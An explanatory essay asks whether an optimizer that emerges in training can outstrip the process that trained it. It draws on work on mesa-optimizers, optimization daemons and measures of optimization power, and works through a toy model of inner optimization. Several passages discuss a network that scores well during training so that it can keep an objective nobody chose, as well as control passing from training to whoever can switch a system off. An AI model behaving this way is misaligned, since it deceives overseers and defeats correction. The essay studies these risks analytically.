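# Can an optimizer that emerges in training become more capable than the process that trained it?

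## The question and where it comes from

An optimizer is a process that searches among possibilities for ones that score high on some criterion. A route planner, for example, compares routes and picks the shortest. Most of modern artificial intelligence comes from a far larger search, in which a training algorithm looks for neural network settings that do a task well. Natural selection is also an optimizer, which over millions of years has favored organisms that reproduce well.

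These searches sometimes find systems that can themselves search. A trained network might compare several plans before it acts, in which case one optimizer has produced a network that contains another. Can the inner optimizer become more capable than the process that made it, and if so, how often? Writers on AI safety have touched on this question for about a decade, mostly while asking whether the inner optimizer would have the right goals.

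### Networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function containing a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. An image classifier takes in the brightness of each pixel, multiplies and adds these values layer after layer using the weights, and puts out a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Nobody writes the weights by hand. They start out random, and the first answers are worthless. A training algorithm then runs the network on examples, measures the error, and works out for every weight whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would make the error smaller. It shifts all the weights a little in the helpful direction and begins again, often for a very large number of rounds. This is gradient descent. In symbols, each round replaces the weights *w* with

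*w* − η∇*L*(*w*),

where *L*(*w*) is the error (the "loss") that the network makes with those weights, ∇*L*(*w*) is the list of slopes, one for each weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

The update rule repeatedly follows the local slope. It has no model of cats and no plan for reaching a good network. This simplicity leads to two conflicting intuitions. A network that can look several moves ahead in a game already does something the update rule does not, so it seems easy for a network to become more capable than the process that trained it. But everything in the weights got there through that rule and the training data, so it can also seem that the process must have been at least as powerful as anything it produced.

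### Being optimized and optimizing

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized *to do* from what, if anything, it optimizes *for*. The paper counts a system as an optimizer only if the system internally searches through possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights, as does a planning algorithm, which searches through possible plans.

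A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs for one that would hold water. Similarly, training has heavily optimized an ordinary image classifier for low error, but the classifier generally does no optimizing itself.

The bottle cap example comes from an earlier blog post, Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits it to Abram Demski. Filan uses it against a natural definition of optimization based only on results, under which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. By that definition, the cap optimizes for water in the bottle. Filan concedes that one can avoid this counterexample, because "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of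 a cap than "optimizer" is. He therefore adds a second example, his liver, which is complicated. He could not earn money without it, but it would be odd to say that it optimizes his bank balance.

A commenter on Filan's post suggested that a test based on behaviour could still work. Imagine a superintelligent bottle cap that has its own manufacturing arms and aims to stay on the bottle. It would succeed even against thieves and can openers, while an ordinary cap succeeds only in a narrow range of circumstances, so perhaps an optimizer is a system that succeeds in a wide range of them. Filan wanted a definition that could be applied by examining a system's code without running it. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had developed one. Hubinger and colleagues also grant that no general and precise definition exists. They say that this, together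 with how little anyone can learn from a network's internals, makes it hard to tell whether a given network is an optimizer. The essay *The ground of optimization* draws the boundary differently, defining an "optimizing system" as a physical process without dividing it into a part that optimizes and a part that gets optimized.

It is hard to compare capability without some distinction between systems that optimize and systems that have only been optimized. A network that plays chess well might apply finely tuned rules of thumb learned in training, or it might search through continuations during the game and pick the best. Its moves could be identical either way. In the first case, gradient descent did the optimizing. In the second, the network does some of it too, so its search can be compared with the one that produced it. The essay *Optimisation* draws a similar contrast between behaviour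 that something has selected for an outcome and behaviour guided by predictions about the outcome. It adds that the two are often mixed, and that every predictive optimizer emerged from a selective one and tends to keep some trace of it.

### Base optimizer and inner optimizer

When training produces a network that itself optimizes, there are two optimizers. The *base optimizer* is the process that produces a system by selecting or adjusting it, such as gradient descent or natural selection. The *base objective* is the criterion it selects by, such as training loss or reproductive fitness. An *inner optimizer* is an optimizer that is part of what the base optimizer produced. Its objective is the criterion its search uses to score possibilities. No programmer wrote that objective down, but it was associated with good performance in training.

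Hubinger and colleagues use "inner optimizer" to mean the network itself, insofar as it carries out an optimization process. They warn against picturing a small agent inside the network that steers it, as the word "inner" might suggest. An inner optimizer is one kind of algorithm that gradient descent might find, just as it might find a set of rules of thumb. The base optimizer they mostly have in mind is also a plain algorithm, not an intelligent agent deciding to build a helper.

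The older literature often considered a base optimizer that is itself intelligent. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, the page that gave the subject its first widely used name, describes a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that has been heavily optimizing one of its internal systems when a new optimizer emerges from that system and takes over. The new optimizer's goal is to maximize something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. An intelligent base optimizer could in principle foresee this danger, which gradient descent cannot. An argument about whether the base optimizer or the new one ends up stronger may well hold for one kind of base optimizer and fail for the other.

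### From daemons to mesa-optimizers

Arbital was a website meant as a successor to Wikipedia. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others wrote much of its material on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) between about 2015 and 2017, according to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* on the discussion forum LessWrong. The project ended in 2017, and LessWrong later took over its public pages. Arbital's index *By Likes* lists Yudkowsky as the author of the page on daemons. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates that page to "probably" 2016 and traces a similar idea to a December 2003 mailing-list post by Wei Dai. It also lists two February 2017 posts by Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on whether ideal or maximally efficient agents would have a daemon problem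 at all.

The Arbital page starts from the observation that enough optimization pressure on a system can turn it into an optimizer. The classic case is human beings, whom natural selection produced. The page defines a daemon as an optimizer that emerges from heavy optimization of some system, "especially" one that is powerful, or "more powerful than the previous system", or misaligned with that system. So from the start the definition covered optimizers more capable than the process that produced them, but greater capability was only one of several aggravating features, and even a weak optimizer could count as a daemon.

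Eli asks the question directly in a note below the article, under the heading "Eli's personal notes". Eli is interested in how often a crystallized optimizer will be "more powerful / more intelligent" than the system that gave rise to it, and reports conflicting intuitions about the answer without saying what they are. Any answer has to settle two points that the note leaves open. The first is whether "more powerful" and "more intelligent" mean the same thing. They need not, since natural selection designed the eye and few people would call natural selection intelligent. The second is whether to count all the inner optimizers that some training process might produce, or only those that real training processes do produce. The frequency could be very different in the two groups.

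In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for what this literature had been calling a daemon or an inner optimizer, and said they hoped to supplant the older framework. They thought "optimization daemon" could mislead because it came out of discussions of humans and evolution and carried "anthropomorphic connotations." They meant *mesa* as the opposite of *meta*, since a meta-optimizer sits one layer above the base optimizer and a mesa-optimizer sits one layer below. The new term caught on. The edit history of the LessWrong wiki entry shows "mesa-optimization" replacing "optimization daemons" line by line, and the Alignment Forum's *Mesa-Optimization* page now keeps the older names only in its history.

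The change made the concept cleaner and removed relative power from it. The 2019 glossary defines a mesa-optimizer as a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer, at any level of ability. Eli's question is not one of the paper's two, which are when such algorithms arise and what they will aim at.

The term "learned optimizer" causes more practical confusion. In machine learning, it usually means a trained replacement for a hand-written training algorithm. Instead of the formula above, a second network, itself trained for the job, decides how to change the first network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues class this as meta-optimization and set it aside, even though their paper's title includes the phrase "learned optimization". Researchers who train a replacement for gradient descent set out to produce an optimizer, whereas an inner optimizer can appear in training for any task that searching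 helps with. "Learned update rule" is a safer name for the trained replacement. Both bear on whether a process can produce something better than itself, but a learned update rule that beats gradient descent at training networks doesn't prove that ordinary training produces inner optimizers that do the same.

### Why relative capability matters for safety

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem of goals with a maze. An agent earns reward for reaching a door, and all the doors in training are red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may navigate competently to the red objects. This would be worrying in a more advanced system because of the agent's competence. An agent that gets lost in the new maze also fails, but it does not skillfully bring about an unintended outcome.

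If an inner optimizer could never become more capable than the base optimizer, the strength of the training process would limit the harm the inner optimizer could do. Developers who kept the training process weak would know that its products were weak too. If the inner optimizer can become more capable, developers lose that assurance.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that an inner optimizer can adjust its actions to a new situation at once, whereas the base optimizer can only modify it afterwards. Once training has ended, the network's outputs no longer depend on the base objective at all. They also describe a case where relative speed might matter during training. A network with its own objective might pursue the base objective because it plans around the fact that training would otherwise alter its own. The outcome could then depend on whether it refines its estimate of the base objective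 faster than training corrects its own objective. Gradient descent makes only a small change for any one mistake, so a network whose memory lasted from one training episode to the next could build on its earlier reasoning and improve its estimate before that correction happened. It would then score well while keeping an objective that nobody chose. Hubinger and colleagues called this analysis speculative, and in 2019 they described networks with that sort of memory as completely hypothetical.

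Arbital approaches safety through prevention. Its page lists four conditions, at least one of which should hold wherever there is any kind of optimization pressure.

One is that the pressure is too weak to create daemons, and that people can know this reliably. The page says this seems true "of all current systems", except for the part about knowing it reliably. That remark dates from about 2016 and is now somewhat out of date. By 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had cited two research groups that claimed to have trained networks that run their own learning procedures, but still judged that no existing system produced *dangerous* inner optimizers.

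Another is that the space of possible solutions is too restricted to contain a daemon, no matter how thoroughly it is searched. Arbital's example is a three-layer network with no feedback loops and fewer than a trillion neurons. A lookup table that stores a separate answer for every input is a more extreme example. Where this holds, there is no inner optimizer to compare with the base optimizer. But such systems also lack the generality that makes larger networks useful.

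The remaining two conditions assume that the base optimizer is an intelligent AI. In one, it understands optimization well enough to avoid creating separate mechanisms that reason. In the other, it creates only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties. If the original AI has a shutdown button, for example, the same button must stop the subagent, and the two together must not optimize too hard. The first condition requires more than a rule against one particular type of daemon, according to the page, because the search may settle on the nearest type that the rule doesn't cover. Gradient descent has no understanding, so it cannot meet either condition by itself. With today's training methods, the people who run the training have to recognize and vet an inner optimizer, using whatever tools they have for looking inside the network. For an intelligent base optimizer, much presumably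 depends on which side is more capable, since it is far easier to check the goals of a subagent it can out-think than those of one that can anticipate the check.

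## What it means for one optimizer to be more capable than another

Eli's note put "more powerful" beside "more intelligent", but an optimizer can be one without being the other. Gradient descent usually needs a huge number of examples, yet it works on almost any task that someone can score. A chess program may look many moves ahead but be unable to do anything else. Which is more capable depends on which abilities we compare. It also depends on what we mean by "gradient descent", which could be the arithmetic of a single update or an entire training run on a building full of computers.

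### Counting bits

The most direct measure comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes by the optimizer's own preferences, and some way of counting them. One takes the outcome that the optimizer reached, counts the outcomes that are at least as good, and divides by the total. That fraction is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Optimization power in bits is the number of times one must halve the whole space to get down to that fraction:

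bits = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached).

If an optimizer picks the best of 1,024 options, a random pick would match it once in 1,024 tries. Halving 1,024 ten times gives 1, so the result counts as 10 bits. If the optimizer picks the 256th best, a random pick would do at least as well a quarter of the time, so the result counts as only 2 bits. Because the scale is logarithmic, even a one-in-a-trillion result comes to only about 40 bits. Yudkowsky notes that getting a play as good as Shakespeare's by randomly shuffling a book's letters would take far more than a trillion tries.

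The number of bits in a selection depends on the set of options as well as on the choice. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby illustrated this in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), where he imagines that he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He decides on Green, which is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then selects the same plumber by finding Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection.

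Measuring optimization in bits is awkward for comparing a base optimizer with an inner one, because the comparison is informative only if both choose from the same set. Gradient descent selects among settings of a network's weights, while the network might select among a few dozen legal chess moves. Gradient descent could easily score higher in bits, but that wouldn't show that it plays better chess.

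The measure also leaves out effort. A blind search that tries 1,024 options at random and keeps the best will typically score about 10 bits. Each further bit doubles the number of tries, so 20 bits takes about a million. Someone who can ask yes-or-no questions that each rule out half the options gets the same 10 bits with ten questions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly suggested that an optimizer that can only move uphill in a landscape seems weaker than one that finds the highest of many peaks, even if the two summits are equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the size of the target, and that the difficulty of finding it depends on the search method.

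In a later discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, a defender of the measure argued that it already accounts for resource use, because a system that runs out of time or memory before finishing achieves zero bits. This works if both optimizers get the same time and memory, but a training run and a single use of the trained network generally don't.

Dividing by time does not solve the problem either. Richard Kennaway proposed bits per second in a comment on MinibearRex's 2012 rerun of the post, but immediately objected that the rate would rise with clock speed, and that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent.

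### Speed, examples and foresight

Speed is still worth comparing, but it isn't the same as intelligence. Wiener (1960) observed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines often surpass people at tasks by being faster and more precise, without being more intelligent.

The number of examples an optimizer needs is separate from its speed. One system might need a million examples and process them in a minute, while a person needs three and takes an hour. Counting examples suits cases where a base optimizer and an inner optimizer learn the same kind of thing, because researchers can give both the same data and see which needs fewer examples to improve.

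Foresight is harder to score, because it may look like failure for a while. Which of two agents is better can therefore depend on how long they are measured. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compares two agents that earn rewards in repeated cycles. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle. The other explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 per cycle on average, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at about cycle 640 and leads from then on.

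A common fix is to discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *i* cycles away by γ^*i* for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.95, an agent will not plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. The problem then becomes choosing γ, because for any horizon, some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter point out that looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Gradient descent would do badly on any test of foresight, since its rule uses only the slope at the current weights. A network that compares even two plans by their predicted results has more foresight than gradient descent.

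### Range, and the total achieved

Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure of intelligence for any system, and they built it on range. Their informal definition is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in *E*.

Here π is the agent, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has no short program. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum, so one that takes ten more bits to describe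 counts for 1/1,024 as much.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it does extremely well in one fairly complex environment, which has a small weight, and badly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter add that Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

Nobody can compute *K* exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition. The weights are also open to dispute. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts which reference computer defines program length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects using Occam's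 razor (the preference for simpler hypotheses) to justify the weights. These disputes matter a great deal when each of two agents does better in some environments, but less when one does better in all of them, because any choice of weights then puts that agent ahead.

Applying the measure to gradient descent would require turning it into an agent, perhaps by connecting an untrained network to each environment and letting it train as it acts. Such an agent might learn something useful in many environments. A trained network that plays only chess would score much like Deep Blue. So a narrow inner optimizer can excel at its task and still do well in fewer environments than the process that trained it, because that process can also train networks for other tasks.

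One can also compare optimizers by how much each has achieved over all the time it had. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky separates an optimizer's generality, or the range of tasks it can handle, from its cumulative power, or whether its products build on one another. A cat learns throughout its life, but that learning disappears when it dies, so cats' brains have changed the world little compared with the evolution that produced them. People accumulate results through language and writing, and they design things too quickly for natural selection to play much part. A network that adapts to each input and then starts afresh is more like the cat. It could learn faster than gradient descent within each input and still achieve much less in total than the training run, which keeps its progress in the weights.

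### Whether there is one scale at all

These measures may not all reflect a single underlying quantity. Planes, which human engineers designed, are faster than birds, which evolved, but birds are more flexible and can reproduce. Evolution tests organisms against many demands at once over an enormous period, so it produces solutions that work for reasons nobody wrote down. Engineers can attend to only a few variables at a time, but once they understand a principle, they can deliberately scale it up. It would be strange to call either evolution or human engineering simply the better optimizer.

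The objection holds against any claim that one optimizer is more capable than another if the claim doesn't specify at what, but some comparisons are still meaningful. An inner optimizer that needs fewer examples than the base optimizer to reach the same accuracy on the same task is ahead in that respect, which might matter to someone worried about its behaviour. An optimizer ahead on every measure would be more capable in any ordinary sense.

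The choice of goal can also decide in advance which optimizer counts as more capable. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Many highly capable people would look incompetent if scored by evolution's criterion. Yudkowsky's measure avoids this problem by using each optimizer's own preferences, which seems right for a question about capability.

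### Four things called the base optimizer

"Base optimizer" can refer to at least four things, and they differ greatly in how hard they are to beat.

The narrowest definition of the training process is the update rule alone. In its plain form, the rule keeps no record of earlier updates except the weights. Anything that plans can easily exceed it in foresight.

A whole training run includes the update rule, the computing power, the data and the number of rounds. Much of what a trained network can do comes from regularities in the data, which the update rule does not contain. An editor's introduction to Ashby's papers similarly describes the true designer of a machine that learns from experience as the explicit designer together with the environment, because the environment supplies information that improves the design.

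In a still broader sense, the training process includes the human designers, who choose the task, the data and the network's architecture, and who change something and train again if the result is poor. An inner optimizer could plan far better than any update rule and still be much less capable than this combination of people and machines.

Finally, the base optimizer could itself be an intelligent agent, like the hypothetical AI on Arbital's page. In Ashby's more familiar example, the directors of a firm appoint a personnel manager, who then selects the rest of the staff. An intelligent base optimizer can also have foresight and range, so an inner optimizer that plans does not necessarily surpass it in any respect.

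Two people arguing about whether a network can surpass gradient descent may not disagree, because one may mean the update formula and the other the full training run.

### The accounting puzzle

A training run can make chess moves only through the network it is training. If the network has learned to search through continuations, that search contributes to the run's good results, which raises the question of whether to credit the network or the run.

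If the training run is credited with everything, its total is what it would have achieved without the inner search plus what the inner search added. That total exceeds the inner optimizer's share as long as the run would have achieved something on its own. Under this way of assigning credit, the inner optimizer can never count as more capable than the run, whatever the network can do.

Yudkowsky describes the same ambiguity in Deep Blue. Its programmers optimized it once, but it has to search again in every game. He notes that someone who sees an obvious program for computing many solutions will find producing all of them no more impressive than writing the program. Someone counting the program's own work would count each solution separately.

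The dispute is much older than today's neural networks. Wiener rejected the common view that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put in, partly on the evidence of a checkers program that could beat the man who wrote it, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel replied in the same journal four months later that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He wrote that the intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel knew that his program played better than he did. Both men could be right, because Samuel was tracing where the program's aims and rules came from, while Wiener was looking at what it could do.

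Ashby argues that a designer can use a small amount of selection to bring into action something that does most of the selecting. He is answering the objection that a machine can do no more than its designer, because it can select only what the designer made it select. He suggests that medieval engineers must have argued in the same way that no machine could amplify a man's power, since none could give out more work than he put in. Yet a stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running. Energy is conserved both when he lifts the coal and when it burns, but the coal supplies much more energy than he does.

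Ashby's demonstration was the Homeostat, a machine made of four connected boxes that each moved a needle. He specified that the needles should settle at the centre, and supplied about 300,000 combinations of internal settings from a table of random numbers. When a disturbance upset the needles, the machine tried one combination after another until they were stable again. If only a single combination had worked, finding it would have been an 18-bit selection that no designer made. Ashby allows that the designer has, in a sense, selected the outcome, because it ultimately followed from his actions. But giving the designer full credit for the outcome does not imply that the machine can do no more than the designer can.

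For some purposes, it is right to give the training process full credit for the inner optimizer's work. A company that wants to predict how well its next trained system will play chess should include any search the network does. So should anyone deciding whether a training run was worth its cost, or who is responsible for the result. Keeping a single total also avoids counting the inner optimizer's work twice.

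Crediting a training run with everything its network achieves doesn't help us compare their capabilities, since it gives the same result whether the network plans badly or better than any human being. By the same rule, the run's achievements would belong to the programmers, and theirs to natural selection, which produced their brains. The rule is especially strained for behaviour outside training. Hubinger and colleagues mention that human brains produce behaviour that is completely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. Evolution never selected organisms for how well they built computers, so crediting it with computers tells us very little about what evolution can do.

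A more useful comparison is to give both optimizers the same new problem, or to measure how well the base optimizer does when the network cannot search. One can also try to divide the bits between the two levels, but this requires assumptions about which possibilities each level was choosing from.

### A calculator, a game program and a student

A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than the people who designed it, but it outperforms them at very few tasks. It is also not an optimizer on Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it follows a fixed procedure and doesn't search. It still looks powerful when measured in bits. The product of two five-digit numbers is one string among roughly ten billion, so each correct answer is worth about 33 bits against random guessing.

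The measure in bits is misleading here because random guessing is the wrong baseline for a problem with a known procedure. Yudkowsky makes the related point that people think a solution takes little optimization if it seems obvious to them, even when a chimpanzee would have great difficulty finding it. One commenter on his post suggests that checkers might require no optimization power at all, now that a program can play it provably correctly. Another replies that it would be odd to stop calling something an optimization problem once somebody has solved it. Hubinger and colleagues require an actual search, which at least excludes the calculator as an optimizer.

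Game programs do search, so they are a better test. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) acknowledged that a chess machine might well defeat its program's designer. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification*, a chess computer can be no better than its designer if the programmer lists every good move, but it can exceed the designer if it considers more alternatives and remembers what succeeded.

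*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that could learn to play better than its author after 8 or 10 hours of machine time. Samuel gave it the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features without their weights. The program looked at least three moves ahead in the opening, scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features such as the advantage in pieces, and chose its move on the assumption that the opponent would reply as well as possible. Wiener puts the learning time at 10 to 20 hours and notes that such programs were still clumsy in the endgame.

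The program was therefore better than Samuel at checkers, but he could do a far wider range of things and had the foresight to write a program that would improve. If we instead take the program's weight-adjusting procedure as the base optimizer, the player was more capable than that too, since the procedure only adjusted weights and could not play a game by itself. Whether the program counts as more capable depends on what we compare it with.

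A student who surpasses a teacher comes closer to what people usually mean by "more capable". The student may eventually be quicker, need fewer examples and solve a wider range of problems. But a teacher is a base optimizer only in a loose sense, because the teacher did not make the student's brain and the student also learns from books and other people. The conclusion of the full-credit argument is obviously wrong in this case, because a teacher can deserve some credit for a student's theorems without being as good a mathematician as the student.

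### Ability and control

The 1950 Scientific American text adds that a designer who was annoyed enough at losing could easily weaken the machine's play. The machine would be the better player, but the designer would still decide how well it played. So ability at a task is different from the power to determine what happens to the other optimizer.

Samuel's checkers program shows that a person can change what an optimizer pursues without being good at its task. One term in the program's scoring formula rewards having more pieces than the opponent. If someone reverses that term's sign, the program plays to lose its pieces, and further learning only makes it better at losing them.

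Gradient descent can rewrite every weight of a network far more intelligent than itself, and it needs no understanding to do so. If the training labels are wrong, it will make even a brilliant network worse. So the training process can change anything in the network even though it is simpler than the network.

During training, control mostly runs from the training process to the network. Yudkowsky observes that genes generally do not optimize natural selection, with a few exceptions such as sexual recombination. Similarly, the weights of an ordinary network do not alter the update rule. A network might still influence how training changes it, for example by scoring well to protect its own objective. Once training stops, gradient descent can no longer change the network, and control passes to whoever can restart training or switch the system off.

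Differences in ability can turn into differences in control. Wiener's example is a clever Greek slave who dominates the actions of a less intelligent Roman master, although the master has the formal authority. Wiener also warns that if a machine works faster than people can follow, they may learn too late that they should have turned it off. They may also not know how to stop it, like the sorcerer's apprentice, who nearly drowns because he does not know the words that would stop the broom.

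Counting bits of optimization does not separate an optimizer's ability from its resources. A network with little ability but a great deal of money could steer events much further than a brilliant network with no access to anything. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised a similar objection, that wealth and power also let people achieve outcomes that would otherwise be unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that he defined intelligence as efficient optimization across domains, not as raw optimization power in an arbitrary domain.

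With a whole training run as the base optimizer, unless a row names another, the readings compare as follows.

| Reading | What one compares | Can the inner optimizer be ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | How rare a result each reaches from the same set of options | Yes, but the comparison means little unless both have the same budget |
| Speed | Time each takes to reach a given result | Yes, and this alone does not show intelligence |
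| Examples needed | Data each requires to reach the same accuracy | Yes |
| Range | Performance across many kinds of environment | Yes, but a narrow inner optimizer will be far behind |
| Foresight | How well each chooses by predicted consequences | Easily against an update rule; much harder against human designers or an intelligent agent |
| Total achievement | Everything each has produced in all the time it had | Yes, most plausibly if its results accumulate |
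| Full credit | The base optimizer's total, including the inner optimizer's work | Never, because of how one counts |
| Control | Which can alter or stop the other | Hardly during ordinary training; afterwards it depends on the people and systems around it |

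## How much optimization a training process hands over

Training can settle in advance how a network will respond to each kind of situation, or it can produce a network that works out a response when the situation arises. Hubinger and colleagues built a small mathematical model of this trade-off. It gives conditions under which an inner optimizer would do most of the optimization, measured in bits, where each bit halves the space of possibilities. The model therefore bears on how often training is likely to produce a strong inner optimizer, but it doesn't measure which optimizer is more capable in general.

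### The model

Suppose that an environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, or way of choosing actions. The base optimizer has *P* bits of optimization power, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. An inner optimizer contributes *x* bits in whatever situation it meets, and finding one that strong costs the base optimizer *f*(*x*) bits. The remaining *P* − *f*(*x*) bits go into tuning the network's responses directly. Since the situations have no policy in common, this tuning has to cover each of them separately, and each gets only (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* bits. The inner optimizer can put all its effort into the situation at hand. The total for each situation is therefore

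(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

The model assumes that training arrives at the *x* that makes this total largest, without spending more than *P*.

Making the inner optimizer one bit stronger adds one bit of optimization in each of *N* situations, or *N* bits in total. This is worthwhile as long as the base optimizer uses fewer than *N* bits to find the extra bit. In a more varied environment, *N* is larger, so a stronger inner optimizer is worth finding.

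Hubinger and colleagues leave *f* unspecified. If, for example, *f*(*x*) = *x*² and *P* = 10,000, the best *x* is *N*/2, up to a limit of 100 bits, where finding the inner optimizer uses the whole budget.

| Kinds of situation (*N*) | Inner optimizer, bits per situation | Direct tuning, bits per situation | Inner optimizer, bits over all situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 5,000 |
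| 115 | about 58 | about 58 | about 6,600 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100,000 |

With 10 kinds of situation, the inner optimizer hardly matters, since direct tuning alone would supply 1,000 bits per situation and direct tuning combined with the inner optimizer supplies 1,002.5. With 200 kinds, direct tuning alone would supply 50 bits per situation, while the inner optimizer supplies 100. Its total over all 200 is 20,000 bits, twice what the base optimizer used to find it.

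The factor of two comes from the assumed formula for the bits needed to produce the inner optimizer, not from variety. At *N* = 10, the inner optimizer also returns 50 bits for the 25 used to produce it. If producing it took *x*³ bits, it would return three times as many bits as it took, for as long as the budget allowed. Greater variety increases the inner optimizer's share of the total and, once the budget is used up, its return as well.

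A linear cost function, *f*(*x*) = *cx*, gives an all-or-nothing result. The total becomes *P*/*N* + *x*(1 − *c*/*N*), so extra inner optimization lowers the total when *N* is below *c* and raises it when *N* is above *c*. With *c* = 50 and the same budget, the best split uses no inner optimizer when the environment has 49 kinds of situation, and puts the entire budget into a 200-bit inner optimizer when it has 51. At 50, every split is equally good. So two plausible-looking cost functions give different predictions about whether a small increase in variety should produce a slightly stronger inner optimizer or a sudden jump.

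### Whether the two kinds of bits are interchangeable

The formula in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, adds bits from training to bits from the inner optimizer, although the two choose from different sets of options. When the argument was presented on an online forum, one reader asked how many times gradient descent halves its search space. Another suggested counting the halvings needed to get from all possible weight settings to those with a loss at least as low as the one training reached. This gives a number in principle, but halving the set of weights need not halve the set of moves worth considering in a particular chess position. Selecting one move from 32 legal moves provides at most 5 bits, so if tuning has already narrowed the choice to two moves, even a perfect search can add only one more.

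Tuning and search may also be poor substitutes for each other. Hubinger and colleagues argued that to play chess well, a plain network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which compares possible continuations. A commenter thought that a large enough collection of rules of thumb would be enough. They discussed AlphaZero, which combines a trained network with a hand-written search. In reply, an author estimated that the network alone played at about the level of an International Master, which is very strong but not superhuman.

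Another commenter invented a game where rules of thumb seem useless. In the one-player version, the player starts with a random string and adds "A" or "B" to it ten times. After each turn, a scrambling function replaces the string with one that has no visible relation to it. The player wins if the final string begins with a 1 in binary. A random player wins half the time, so a win represents only one bit of optimization, and anyone who can try out a few sequences in advance will almost always find a winning one. But the game has no pattern that training could tune the network to. The commenter who favored rules of thumb replied that he had meant "realistic" tasks, but admitted he did not know how to define them.

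### What counts as a different situation

*N* is hard to determine. Hubinger and colleagues compare two environments. One has broad features that never change but random details, and the other has two categories of broadly similar situations. It is unclear which has the larger *N*. They suggest holding variety fixed at every level of description except one and asking what happens as variety changes at that level. This is enough to determine the direction of the effect, but not to predict whether a real training set is above or below the crossover at 115.

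Real situations also have a lot in common. Learning English grammar helps with both letters and recipes, so the base optimizer doesn't have to divide that part of its tuning by *N*. A commenter on Hubinger and colleagues' post made this point about GPT-2, an early language model that did well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting the next word. Shared structure like this makes direct tuning more effective than the formula suggests.

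The amount of optimization needed to produce an inner optimizer might also depend on *N*. The model assumes that it doesn't, on the grounds that optimization is a general procedure that looks much the same everywhere. One commenter called this blatantly false for anything less than an idealized universal reasoner. Practical optimizers depend on knowledge of their domain, and many problems that are hard in general are easy when they have a particular structure. The reply was that the amount would vary somewhat, but that environments differ mostly in how much optimization they themselves require. The commenter had the opposite intuition.

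The result depends heavily on which side of this disagreement is right. Suppose the optimization needed to produce the inner optimizer grows in proportion to variety, say *f* = *x*²*N*/100, which matches the earlier example at *N* = 100. The best *x* is then 50 whether there are 10 kinds of situation or 400. Beyond 400, the budget is too small for 50 bits, and *x* falls. As variety increased, the inner optimizer would still supply a larger share of the total, because direct tuning would be divided among more kinds of situation, but it would never become stronger.

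### The limit on computation at run time

Hubinger and colleagues note that *x* has a maximum, because a network has only so much computing power when it runs. The limit is severe for simple kinds of search. Finding a 50-bit result by blind trial takes about 10¹⁵ attempts, and a 100-bit result about 10³⁰. An inner optimizer could find such results only if its search were well guided, which presumably makes the optimizer itself harder for training to find.

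If the network can supply at most 20 bits and the original *x*² cost still applies, the inner optimizer reaches its limit at *N* = 40 and overtakes direct tuning only at *N* = 480, instead of 115.

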